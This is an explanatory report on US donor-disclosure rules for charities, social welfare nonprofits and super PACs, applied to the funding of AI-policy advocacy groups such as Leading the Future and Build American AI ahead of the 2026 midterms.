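# Who Pays for AI Policy Advocacy: Donor Disclosure and Undisclosed Money in the United States, 2023 to 2026

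## What must charities, social welfare groups and super PACs disclose?

Some legislators, companies and campaigners in the United States want binding safeguards on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while others want light rules or a single federal set that would displace the states' own. Both sides took the dispute into the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of that vote, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that presses for tighter election-money laws. That total includes donors linked to OpenAI and to its rival Anthropic, whose money went to opposite sides of the dispute. People who see an advertisement or policy paper on AI have reason to ask who paid for it, because the payer may profit from the rule it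 recommends or may want a competitor held back. How much they can find out depends mostly on the legal form of the group that took the money.

Complaints about "hidden money" can refer to several different things. A group may never name its donors, and its political or advocacy spending is then usually called "dark money." A group may name its donors but say little about whom it paid. It may disclose everything, but only after the election. Or an advertisement or paid post may run without its sponsor's name. A group can be open about some of these things and not others. The forms described below relate to the first three.

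### Charities

Think tanks and research institutes usually organise as charities, or 501(c)(3)s, after the part of the tax code that covers them. Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to social welfare groups or super PACs. In return, federal tax law prohibits charities from any campaign activity, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), a paper that congressional staff wrote for a Senate hearing. A charity may urge legislators to pass or kill a bill as long as lobbying stays a minor part of its work. It can swap this loose test for a numerical limit on its lobbying spending, set at a fifth of the first $500,000 it spends in a year plus smaller fractions of the rest, up to $1 million in all.

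Most larger charities file Form 990, an annual tax return that anyone may read. They report their income, spending and officers' pay, and name their five best-paid outside contractors among those who earned more than $100,000. They need not name any other contractors, such as consultants or advertising firms, so even a complete return leaves out much about whom a charity paid.

Filers list their donors on Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), the general threshold is $5,000 in a year, and filers may ignore separate gifts of less than $1,000 when adding up a donor's total. Charities that get at least a third of their support from the public list only donors who gave more than $5,000 and more than 2 per cent of the year's contributions. In the IRS's example, a charity with $700,000 in contributions need not list someone who gave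 $11,000, because 2 per cent of its contributions is $14,000.

On Schedule B, a charity gives the IRS the name, address and contribution amount of each donor above the reporting threshold. The public can see the amounts, but the charity may remove names, addresses and anything else that would clearly identify a donor before releasing a copy. The IRS warns filers not to send Schedule B to states that have not asked for it, because a state office might accidentally publish it with the rest of the return.

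The charity reports its grants and lobbying spending in two other attachments. On Schedule I, it names each US organisation that received more than $5,000 and gives the amount and purpose. It reports its lobbying spending on Schedule C. Nonprofits that may take part in elections also use Schedule C to report their election spending, including payments to political committees.

A charity's public tax return lists the organizations it gives grants to, but usually not its donors. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, are an exception. They file Form 990-PF, and the public can read its Schedule B with the donors' names included. A wealthy person who wants to avoid this disclosure can give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity. The sponsor is then listed as the source of the grant, and the person who recommended it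 is not named.

All of this information comes out slowly. According to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, a group's return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after its accounting year ends, and an automatic extension adds six months. A group that uses calendar years can therefore file its 2026 return as late as 15 November 2027, more than a year after the midterms and 22 months after a gift made in January 2026. A group whose accounting year runs from July to June could file its return covering the autumn of 2026 as late as May 2028.

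### Social welfare nonprofits

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare nonprofit, can publish research, run advertisements and employ the same sort of people as a charity, and some groups run both under nearly the same name. Unlike gifts to a charity, gifts to a 501(c)(4) earn no charitable deduction. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may also take part in election campaigns, so long as campaigning is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Certain political expenditures can make it liable for tax.

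A 501(c)(4) social welfare group files the same Form 990 as a charity, with the same schedules and deadlines. On Schedule B, where a charity names its donors, a 501(c)(4) writes "N/A" and fills in the amount. Until 2020 such groups did send donors' names to the IRS, which kept them from the public. Final regulations published on 28 May 2020 ended that practice for nearly all groups except charities and political organisations, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). A 501(c)(4) must still record its donors' names and give them to the IRS on request, but people who read its Form 990 will not see them.

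Some donors can still be identified. Any donor named in a group's application for tax exemption is public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. The amounts on Schedule B are also public, even where the names are not, so a reader who knows that a company gave exactly $20 million in a given year can look for a $20 million line. A match would confirm a suspected donation, but this method would rarely uncover one that nobody suspected.

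Until it files its annual return, a 501(c)(4) does not have to tell the public how much money it has, let alone who gave it. Innovation Council Action, a group promoting President Trump's AI policy, announced in March 2026 that it would spend $100 million. Nearly three months later, the AI policy news outlet Transformer searched federal and state records and found no sign of any spending, according to its article *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. The group's spokesperson insisted that earlier reporting on its spending was accurate. Outsiders had no document they could use to check either account and were not yet entitled to one.

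### The primary activity limit

The statute requires a 501(c)(4) to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. The IRS has long read that word to mean "primarily", so it allows a social welfare group to engage in some political activity for or against candidates, as long as this is not the group's primary activity.

The IRS has never set by regulation how much of a group's activity must be social welfare. The closest it has come is in training papers for the staff who rule on exemption applications, which the publisher Tax Analysts obtained through a freedom of information request. The papers suggested 51 per cent, according to Bond Case Briefs' *EO Training Materials Suggest 51 Percent Threshold for Social Welfare Activity* (2014). Staff were not to count campaigning towards that share, nor lobbying unrelated to the group's purpose. Congress blocked an attempt to write clearer rules by forbidding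 the IRS to spend any money on the matter in 2016, as the Alliance for Justice's *Primer on Social Welfare Organizations* (2018) recounts. Practitioners still follow a convention that politics must stay under half of spending. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* describes this as the typical interpretation, and adds that a given group might have to stay well below it.

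The arithmetic is simple, and its result is more permissive than "under half" sounds. Let *E* be what the group spends in a year on education, lobbying for its cause and other social welfare work, and let *P* be what it spends on elections. The convention requires

*P* / (*E* + *P*) < 1/2, which is the same as *P* < *E*.

A group that spends $40 million on public education may thus spend almost $40 million on elections. The ceiling is half of the total budget, so it rises as education spending rises. If a cautious lawyer sets the limit at a lower share *s*, the group can spend up to *E* × *s* / (1 − *s*) on elections, where *E* is its education spending. For this group, a 40 per cent limit allows about $26.7 million of election spending, and a 25 per cent limit about $13.3 million.

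This matters for restricted gifts, which the group may use only for purposes the donor has stated, such as public education. Anthropic attached a condition of this kind to the $20 million it gave Public First Action, a safety-aligned 501(c)(4). The restricted money doesn't pay for election advertisements, but it increases *E*, and so increases how much of other people's money the group may lawfully spend on elections. This effect is limited because a group can use the higher ceiling only if it has unrestricted money to spend.

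Public First Action ran a campaign in New Jersey that praised a sitting congressman, Josh Gottheimer, and asked viewers to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Transformer judged that such an advertisement does not necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes, because it does not tell anyone how to vote. If so, it is issue advertising and counts toward *E*, which lets the group spend more on advertisements that do ask for votes. The IRS looks at the circumstances of each case, so a group that relied heavily on this reasoning would be taking a risk, though perhaps not a very large one.

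The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign finance reports and enforces the law on them, applies a separate test to the same groups. A nonprofit whose major purpose is to elect or defeat federal candidates should register as a political committee, which must name its donors. The FEC's lawyers had information that a nonprofit called 45Committee spent more than half its money advocating a federal candidate's election, and they recommended an investigation. Several commissioners blocked it, according to a statement by colleagues who wanted to go ahead. A nonprofit that spends more than half its money this way therefore takes a legal risk under both tests, but neither has automatic consequences.

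### Super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can take and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates but may not give money to a candidate or a party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. Super PACs resulted from two court cases of 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections, and in *SpeechNow v. FEC*, a lower court extended the reasoning to groups that pool money for such spending. Super PACs mainly make independent expenditures, which expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate and are not coordinated with a campaign. Donations to super PACs are not tax-deductible. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the donors they must refuse: foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered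 corporations.

Super PACs disclose far more than charities or social welfare groups. A new super PAC registers with the FEC on Form 1 within ten days of first raising or spending money on a federal election, according to *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026), a guide by the law firm Venable. The registration lists a treasurer and a bank but no donors. The committee's periodic reports, on Form 3X, itemise everyone who has given more than $200 in the calendar year, with the date and amount. For individuals, they also list a mailing address, occupation and employer. The reports itemise the people and firms the committee paid as well, so a super PAC's vendors are far easier to identify than a nonprofit's.

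In an election year, a committee can choose to file monthly or quarterly, which partly determines when these reports appear. Monthly filers report each month's figures by the 20th of the following month, according to the FEC's *2026 Monthly reports*, with two exceptions in the autumn. A pre-election report, due on 22 October and covering activity through 14 October, replaced the November report. A post-election report, due on 3 December and covering activity through 23 November, replaced the December one. Quarterly filers reported on 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, according to the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*. They owed the 22 October report only if they gave or spent money in connection with an election during the first two weeks of that month. Otherwise, their next report covered everything from 1 October to 23 November, according to Nossaman's *Navigating 2026 Compliance*, another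 law firm's calendar.

On either calendar, a super PAC did not have to disclose a gift received on or after 15 October 2026 until 3 December, a month after the election. A quarterly filer could wait until 15 October to disclose a gift received on 1 July. Unlike monthly filers, quarterly filers that spend on a primary must file an extra report before it if they have not already reported the activity. Some committees have used these gaps deliberately, but much of the delay is built into the schedule and affects every committee.

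A group that makes independent expenditures of $10,000 or more on a given election must also report them to the FEC within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before the election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. For the November 2026 election, the 24-hour rule applied from 15 October to 1 November, according to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*.

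The public can learn from these notices, almost immediately, that a committee has entered a race, but they don't name its donors. PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a site that republishes the filings every 15 minutes, includes an entry dated 24 November 2026 for a committee called Bayou Conservative Alliance. It records $67,500 spent on media placement for Blake Miguez, a Republican in a Louisiana House race that had gone to a runoff. Another entry shows the same amount spent against Chauna Banks, a Democrat. A voter there could see who was advertising, for whom and how much it spent, but would have to look for the donors in the committee's periodic reports, which might not cover recent enough donations.

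### When a nonprofit buys the advertisements itself

A 501(c)(4) can campaign without a super PAC by making independent expenditures in its own name. Once these pass $250 for a given election in a calendar year, it must report them quarterly on Form 5, according to the FEC's *Other filers*. It must also file the same 24- and 48-hour notices as a super PAC. A different form applies if it spends more than $10,000 in a year on electioneering communications, which are broadcast advertisements that name a candidate in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election but do not ask for a vote. On that form, a nonprofit corporation has to name only donors who gave $1,000 or more for the purpose of such advertisements.

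Lawyers and FEC commissioners have fought since 2012 over which donors groups must list on Form 5. In November of that year Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that a 501(c)(4) called Crossroads GPS had failed to disclose who funded its election advertisements. In 2015 the commissioners split three to three, one vote short of the four they needed to investigate, and CREW sued.

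Much of the case concerned a difference in wording between the statute and the FEC's regulation. The statute requires a group to identify those who gave "for the purpose of furthering an independent expenditure", but the regulation said "the reported independent expenditure". Under the regulation, a group had to name a donor only if the donor gave with that particular advertisement in mind, which few donors do. A district court struck the regulation down in August 2018 and an appeals court agreed two years later, according to the FEC's *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020). The judges found that the statute requires a group that buys independent expenditures to name everyone who gave it more than $200 in the year to influence federal elections. The group must also mark which of those people gave to support independent expenditures in particular.

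On paper this was a large expansion, but its effect depended on which gifts counted as gifts to influence elections. The FEC (2018) told groups to report donors whose money was "earmarked for political purposes", a phrase it took from the court, but did not say what would make a gift earmarked. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* noted that practitioners interpreted the ruling differently. Four years later the commissioners still could not agree on a definition, so they deleted the invalidated regulation and added a note that the statute remained in force (FEC, *Commission adopts interim final rule on independent expenditure reporting*, 2022).

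The three Republican commissioners then published their own reading, under which a gift is reportable only if the donor designated or restricted it for advertisements that expressly support or oppose a candidate, or gave it in response to an appeal for such advertisements. An unrestricted donation is not reportable, even if the group later spends it on those advertisements. They based this partly on the First Amendment and called the requirement "effectively unenforceable" until the commission defined its terms. Inside Political Law's *FEC Commissioners Issue New Guidance on Donor Disclosure* (2022) concluded that the statement did not bind the commission, but that a broader complaint was unlikely to get four votes because three commissioners supported the statement.

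Two Democratic commissioners took nearly the opposite view in an enforcement case at about the same time, saying that a group had to disclose "nearly all" the donations it received in any reporting period in which it made independent expenditures. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *FEC Emergency Rule Affirms Greater Donor Disclosure Requirements for Nonprofits* (2022), expected many nonprofits to spend on electioneering communications and other activities instead of independent expenditures for the time being.

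The duty to name donors also appears to cover only gifts that arrive in the same quarter as the advertisements, according to Trister Ross (2020), a law firm that advises nonprofits. On that view, a group that first advertises in September does not have to name a donor who gave in March. If the Republican commissioners are right, it also would not have to name a donor who wrote "for your general work" on the check, regardless of the quarter.

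A 501(c)(4) can avoid naming its donors by giving to a super PAC. Such a contribution is not an independent expenditure, so the nonprofit files no Form 5 for it. The super PAC truthfully lists the nonprofit as its donor, but no rule then requires anyone to name the people who gave to the nonprofit. The original source of the money, whether a person or a company, stays out of the record. However, if the nonprofit also buys more than $250 of election advertisements itself, the courts read the statute as requiring it to name people who gave so that it could contribute to candidates, parties or super PACs. A group can therefore best protect its donors by leaving all election advertising to the super PAC.

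### Two bans

Federal contractors may not give to super PACs or make independent expenditures, according to the FEC. This matters for AI companies because several sell to the government. The statute also covers a contractor's gifts to any person "for any political purpose or use", so a company cannot avoid the ban merely by sending its money through a 501(c)(4). The rule is less clear for an unrestricted gift to a nonprofit that does some education and some electioneering, and the obvious solution is a written restriction against political use. The ban applies to the company, but its executives and employees can give their own money in their own names.

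The second ban forbids contributions made in another person's name. Lawyers call the person who lends the name a straw donor. For example, Campaign Legal Center (2022) filed a complaint about a company it calls SQI, which gave $300,000 to a Missouri super PAC on 11 July 2022. The complaint alleged that unknown people had used the company solely to hide that the money was theirs.

Whether a nonprofit is a straw donor or a lawful intermediary depends on who decided where the money would go. If a donor gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) and tells it to send the money to a named super PAC, the nonprofit is a conduit and the super PAC's report is false. If the donor gives to support the group's work, and its officers later choose to fund the super PAC, the nonprofit is the true contributor. The two transactions can look identical on every form anyone files. Only letters, emails or testimony would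 tell them apart, so someone has to investigate, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has not always been willing to do so. In March 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the FEC's decision not to investigate one set of straw donor allegations, according to the agency's summary of the case.

The FEC could not open investigations during the 2026 campaign because it had too few commissioners. It needs four to approve enforcement or issue an advisory opinion. It lost that number in the spring of 2025 and had two at the start of December 2026, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. More than 300 cases were waiting, and nearly a third of those were close to the five-year limit after which they lapse. On 1 December, a Senate committee advanced two nominees who would restore the quorum. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) had reported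 in October that the FEC could not enforce the law before the election. Committees kept filing reports and FEC staff kept publishing them, but there was no prospect of a timely penalty for a late or false report.

### Lobbying reports

A separate system covers direct contact with officials. Organisations that employ lobbyists, and the firms they hire, report to Congress every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Each report lists the client, the individual lobbyists, the bills and topics they worked on, the chambers or agencies they contacted, and the cost to the nearest $10,000. The deadline is the 20th of the month after the quarter ends, so a report on lobbying from April to June is public by 20 July, sooner than a Form 990 would be.

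The reports show who was paid to lobby but reveal little about whose money paid them. If a 501(c)(4) hires a firm, the report names the 501(c)(4) as the client but does not name its donors. A narrow exception covers an outside organisation that contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and also takes an active part in planning or supervising it. The exception does not cover an organisation that only gives money. The reports also do not show which members of Congress a lobbyist met or how the client wanted them to vote. The Act does not count advertisements urging the public to call their representatives, or payments to people who post about a bill online, as lobbying contacts, so a group could spend $10 million on them and report only $50,000 in lobbying.

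### One gift, four routes

Suppose an individual wanted to give $1 million to AI policy advocacy on 1 September 2026, nine weeks before the election. She could have given it to a super PAC, to a 501(c)(4) that then contributed $1 million to a super PAC before the end of the month, to a 501(c)(4) for public education, or to a charity.

| Route | What the FEC's public record shows | What the nonprofit's public tax return shows, by 15 November 2027 at the latest | When the public sees her name |
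|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Her name, address, occupation, employer, and the date and amount of the gift | No such return | By 15 October 2026 if the super PAC files quarterly, by 20 October if monthly |
| 501(c)(4) that funds a super PAC | The nonprofit's name, with the date and amount of its contribution | A $1 million gift with "N/A" for the donor, and the payment to the super PAC | Never |
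| 501(c)(4), for education | Nothing | A $1 million gift with "N/A" for the donor | Never |
| Charity | Nothing | A $1 million gift with the name removed | Never, though the IRS normally receives it |

Some of these answers depend on timing. If she had waited until 15 October to give to the super PAC, her name would have become public on 3 December. Even a nonprofit's own name would have stayed private until 3 December if it had waited until 15 October to pass on the money.

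The second route requires the nonprofit to spend more than $1 million on other, non-electoral work that year to stay within the usual reading of the primary activity limit, and the donor must not have told it where to send the money. If the nonprofit had bought the advertisements itself, her name might have become public on Form 5, due on 15 October. Under the Republican commissioners' reading, that would happen only if she had given for express election advertisements or in response to an appeal for them and, if Trister Ross is right about timing, only if the group had bought some of those advertisements by the end of September.

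She can deduct the gift only if it goes to the charity, which, unlike a 501(c)(4), routinely reports her name to the IRS. But under the 2 per cent rule, a publicly supported charity that took in $50 million or more that year could leave a $1 million donor off Schedule B. The charity cannot spend her money on elections. It may grant some of it to a 501(c)(4) for educational work, in which case Schedule I will name both organisations but not her. If her family's private foundation had given the money instead, its return would have named whichever nonprofit received it.

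"Never" in the table means only that no law requires disclosure. Donors sometimes announce their gifts, as Anthropic did. When a reporter asks about a donor, groups sometimes confirm the name and sometimes decline to. Reporters have few other ways to identify donors who use the second and third routes.

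## Who funds the industry-aligned groups?

The largest industry-aligned operation of the 2026 midterms combined super PACs with a 501(c)(4). Its central group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC that registered on 15 August 2025 and wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. It passes most of its money to two other super PACs, American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. An affiliated 501(c)(4), Build American AI, runs issue advertising. Two political operatives, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, lead the network. The public can trace nearly all of the super PAC money online to a person or a firm, but most of Build American AI's money has no publicly named source.

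### The parent super PAC

Four donors supplied everything that Leading the Future raised in 2025 apart from $210,579 in bank interest, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, gave $25 million on 22 August. Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September. A company listed as "Perplex AI Inc." gave $100,000. The committee filed the report with the FEC on 30 January 2026, so the public waited about five months to see the exact sums.

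The table covers the money through autumn 2026. The 2025 figures come from that filing, and those for the next two quarters come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. In the last row, the donations come from Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), and the transfer comes from *Think Big* (2026), a page of Transformer's campaign finance tracker.

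| Period | New donations | Passed to affiliated groups |
|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | $50.1 million | $5 million to American Mission, $5 million to Think Big, $500,000 to Build American AI |
| January to March 2026 | $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $5 million to American Mission, $5 million to Think Big, $3 million to American Mission Florida |
| April to June 2026 | No large gift, judging by its bank balance | $10 million to American Mission, $10 million to Think Big |
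| July to mid-October 2026 | None by 30 September | At least $4.5 million to Think Big |

Any later gift belongs in the December post-election report.

Some published totals for this network are $50 million too high. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), sent to the FEC in May, lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and another $25 million from each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and so puts the network's funding at over $125 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, also gives $125 million.

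It is easy to count the firm's money twice. The 2025 filing lists the firm's $25 million, then $12.5 million for each of its two founders, labeled "partnership attribution". These two lines divide the firm's gift between the founders and add no money. The committee's own total for contributions that year was $50.1 million, which is too little to include another $25 million. Without the double counting, the firm and its founders gave $50 million over the two years, the Brockmans gave $25 million and Perplex AI gave $100,000, for a total of $75.1 million. Citation Needed, which runs a separate tracker of political money, also arrives at $75.1 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $75.54 million to the end of March, and the difference is probably interest.

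### American Mission, Think Big and their offshoots

Other donors gave American Mission and Think Big little compared with their parent committee, Leading the Future. American Mission reported $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, a company that Campaign Legal Center believes is controlled by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, which sells data and AI systems to governments and businesses. Think Big received $500,000 from Ron Conway, a technology investor and Democratic donor. By October 2026, Leading the Future had supplied $24.5 million of the $25.03 million that Think Big had raised, or 98 per cent. A senior aide was by then telling reporters that Conway regretted giving to the operation, according to Hashim and Irwin.

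Think Big's largest single expense was the $8.16 million it spent opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote an AI safety law and who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The next largest amount it spent on any candidate was $1.43 million, in support of Jesse Jackson Jr. Both committees paid nearly all their money to newly formed Delaware companies, so their reports contain much more information about donors than about vendors.

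The split by party means that the same money can pay for advertisements with opposite messages. Koltai found a Think Big advertisement praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and an American Mission advertisement calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Citation Needed argues that moving money through several committees obscures its original source, which is only partly right for these two super PACs. A viewer who looks up Think Big finds Leading the Future, and a second search finds Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Few voters will do this, but the funding isn't dark money, because each step is on the public record. The argument is much stronger for Build American AI, because a search for the donors behind it finds nothing.

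Two smaller committees complete the network. American Mission Florida is a state committee that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, for governor. Leading the Future gave it $3 million in early 2026 and was its only funder, according to press reports cited by Campaign Legal Center. The other is Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres. It had reported no donations up to 30 September 2026 but had spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, by 1 December, according to Transformer. Hashim and Irwin inferred that the money must have arrived after 30 September. If so, the committee must still name its donors, but South Carolinians voted without knowing who they were.

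### Gifts in a "personal capacity"

The Brockmans and OpenAI have both said the couple gave the $25 million in a personal capacity. Legally, this is a claim that the money was the couple's own. The filing lists OpenAI only as Greg Brockman's employer, which doesn't mean that the company paid. No one has to tell the FEC why he gave or whether he discussed the gift with colleagues first.

It is less clear from the phrase whose interests the gift served. Brockman told WIRED in February 2026 that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission, according to an excerpt in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the company. The same newsletter quotes Teddy Schleifer, a *New York Times* reporter, as saying that personal giving lets a company disown a donation that causes embarrassment while also taking credit for it with politicians who are pleased by it. Schleifer was describing an incentive,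 and his comment is not evidence that OpenAI told any politician the money was its own.

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the *Times* to expect the second half by the end of March, but nothing came in the first or second quarter. In June, Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give more and that he felt terrible about how the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". The public learned of this on 30 September. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the message, which the *Times* obtained.

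The network had announced the promise, but nobody announced the change of mind. A careful reader of the April and July filings could have noticed that the $25 million was missing, but could not have learned why. The message also weakens the idea that the gift was a purely private matter, though it does not make OpenAI the donor. Brockman said he regretted the gift's effect on his employer, and OpenAI's staff seem to have had considerable influence over his money despite having no formal say in it.

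### What OpenAI has denied, and what others have said

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, dated 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had not donated to any super PAC, had no employee-funded political committee and had given nothing to candidates. It added that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations", and wrote in bold type that no outside political group represents its views.

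The public record supports OpenAI on super PAC donations. The company is not among the donors in Leading the Future's 2025 report, nor on Transformer's donor lists for Leading the Future to March 2026 and for Think Big to mid-October. Either committee would have had to report a direct corporate gift in those periods. FEC records cannot establish whether OpenAI gave to Build American AI, because that group is a 501(c)(4).

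Two text messages attracted attention because of that gap. On 3 May 2026 Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, texted a reporter that "for this project I'm funded by four separate entities" and that OpenAI was one of them. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who "run LTF which funds my crew". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports the messages and the responses to them. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

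Leamer ran the organisation, so he was well placed to know who funded it, and he had no obvious reason to invent a funder. But he was writing informally and may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, as people in Washington often did. His second message fits this reading fairly well, since it describes money reaching his group through Leading the Future, which received large donations from the Brockmans and none from OpenAI. The texts are good evidence that a senior person in the network thought of OpenAI as an influential backer, but weak evidence that the company made a payment, which a bank record or donor list could prove.

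The denial that the Brockmans donated to Build American AI also doesn't rule out their having funded it indirectly. Leading the Future gave the group $500,000 on 9 October 2025. By then, Leading the Future had received $50.1 million from donors, almost exactly half of it from the Brockmans.

The evidence about Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, concerns his influence rather than money. In 2025, he, Brockman and the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz took part in early conversations about industry-friendly political work, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage that Obsolete reproduces. WIRED reported that he "helped set up" the super PAC Leading the Future. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Transformer that Lehane was consulted while the super PAC was getting started and had no current involvement. Lehane told WIRED that he had given the group no feedback since its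 launch.

These accounts are compatible. A person can help design an organisation and then leave it alone, and the company's statement of 1 June used the present tense. But the statement omitted Lehane's role at the start, which readers would surely have wanted to know about. Transformer also reported a belief in AI policy circles that Lehane chose Vlasto as co-leader, and noted that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked, though the lack of a denial is weak evidence. Lehane and Vlasto had worked together on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI whom Obsolete quotes, which gives the belief some basis.

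Transformer also noticed that the network's positions had moved in step with OpenAI's. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, once it had passed. Leading the Future came out in favour of New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor, Bores. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures. This pattern is slightly odd if OpenAI had no influence, because the network took twice as much money from Andreessen Horowitz as from the Brockmans. But the network may have softened its line because voters wanted AI regulation and it hoped to win elections.

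The Tech Oversight Project, which accused OpenAI of lying about its role, correctly observed that the Brockmans had supplied roughly a third of Leading the Future's money. The group therefore depended heavily on one OpenAI executive and his wife, and OpenAI's critics can make their main point without proving that the company itself paid. The Brockmans' share of the funding does not show whether the company had any control.

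### The Perplexity gift

The smallest donation to Leading the Future was $100,000 on 22 August 2025, which the filing attributes to "Perplex AI Inc.", at an address in San Francisco. Campaign Legal Center and NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, identify the donor as Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. This donation, unlike the larger ones, raises the question of whether the ban on gifts from federal contractors applies, because it came from a company rather than from individuals like the Brockmans.

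Whether the ban applied depends on which legal entity paid and whether that entity was performing or negotiating a federal contract on the day of the gift. The filing does not include either fact. The entity matters because the ban applies to the company that holds the contract and may not cover a related company. A contract signed months later would not by itself make the donation illegal, but negotiations already under way might. Federal contract awards are public but most negotiations are not, so an outsider could prove a violation more easily than rule one out.

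The donation is therefore a reason to ask a question, but it doesn't establish a violation. Campaign Legal Center, which looks hard for violations, listed the donation in its complaint about the network, but the complaint is against American Mission and Think Big and concerns hidden payees. A super PAC can protect itself by asking corporate donors to certify that they hold no federal contracts, though the FEC's reporting form has no field for their answers.

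### Build American AI

Build American AI exists to advertise about legislation in Congress and in the states, work that a super PAC is less suited to. When it launched in October 2025, a person familiar with its plans said it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Transformer later described a $10 million campaign by Build American AI and Leading the Future for a federal law that would override state AI rules. Build American AI also paid for an influencer campaign about Chinese AI.

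Its only donor on the public record is Leading the Future, which gave it $500,000 in 2025. The filing lists that amount, though the wording of a NOTUS report on the filing could suggest $5 million.

Based on the filings, the super PAC Leading the Future could have sent Build American AI at most about $850,000 by the end of March 2026. Leading the Future spent $24.39 million between its launch and that date. It spent $11.04 million of that in 2025, which leaves $13.35 million for the first quarter of 2026. Transfers to American Mission, Think Big and the Florida committee account for $13 million of the first-quarter spending. So no more than about $350,000 could have gone to Build American AI in that quarter, even if Leading the Future had paid no lawyers or consultants. The other $500,000 is the October transfer.

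If Build American AI spent $10 million by the spring, then over $9 million came from somewhere other than Leading the Future's account. Leamer's remark that Leading the Future "funds my crew" would then be incomplete, unless he meant the people behind the network and not the super PAC itself. The rest of the money most likely came directly from the network's known backers, but this is a guess, and OpenAI has denied that it or the Brockmans gave directly.

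A second gap points the same way. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios. The super PACs had recorded about $76 million in donations, including the money from Conway and Lonsdale's company. The other $64 million or so may include pledges. The announced total may well have counted the Brockmans' undelivered $25 million, and without it the gap shrinks to about $39 million. Some or all of that could be money for Build American AI or other unfulfilled pledges. An organisation's own fundraising announcement is not a reliable account of its income, because a large figure can frighten opponents whether or not the money has arrived.

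Build American AI's tax returns will narrow this down because they should show the size of each large gift, though the 2026 return may not appear until late 2027. Four very large gifts would be consistent with Leamer's text message, while a single one would make it harder to believe.

### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action announced $100 million, but outsiders cannot confirm that it had much money at all. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, welcomed the group. It offered Republicans an alternative to Leading the Future, which had annoyed the White House by also supporting Democrats.

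In June, Transformer looked for the group's money and instead found some strange paperwork. On 29 April, an officer of the group, Charles Gantt, filed to dissolve it, then revoked the filing 11 minutes later. The next day he closed a super PAC with a similar name, Innovation Council PAC, which listed the same website as the nonprofit. The group's spokesperson said its spending plans had never depended on that PAC. Transformer also found nothing from the group in Meta's and Google's advertising records. A video the group posted in late April had 15 views.

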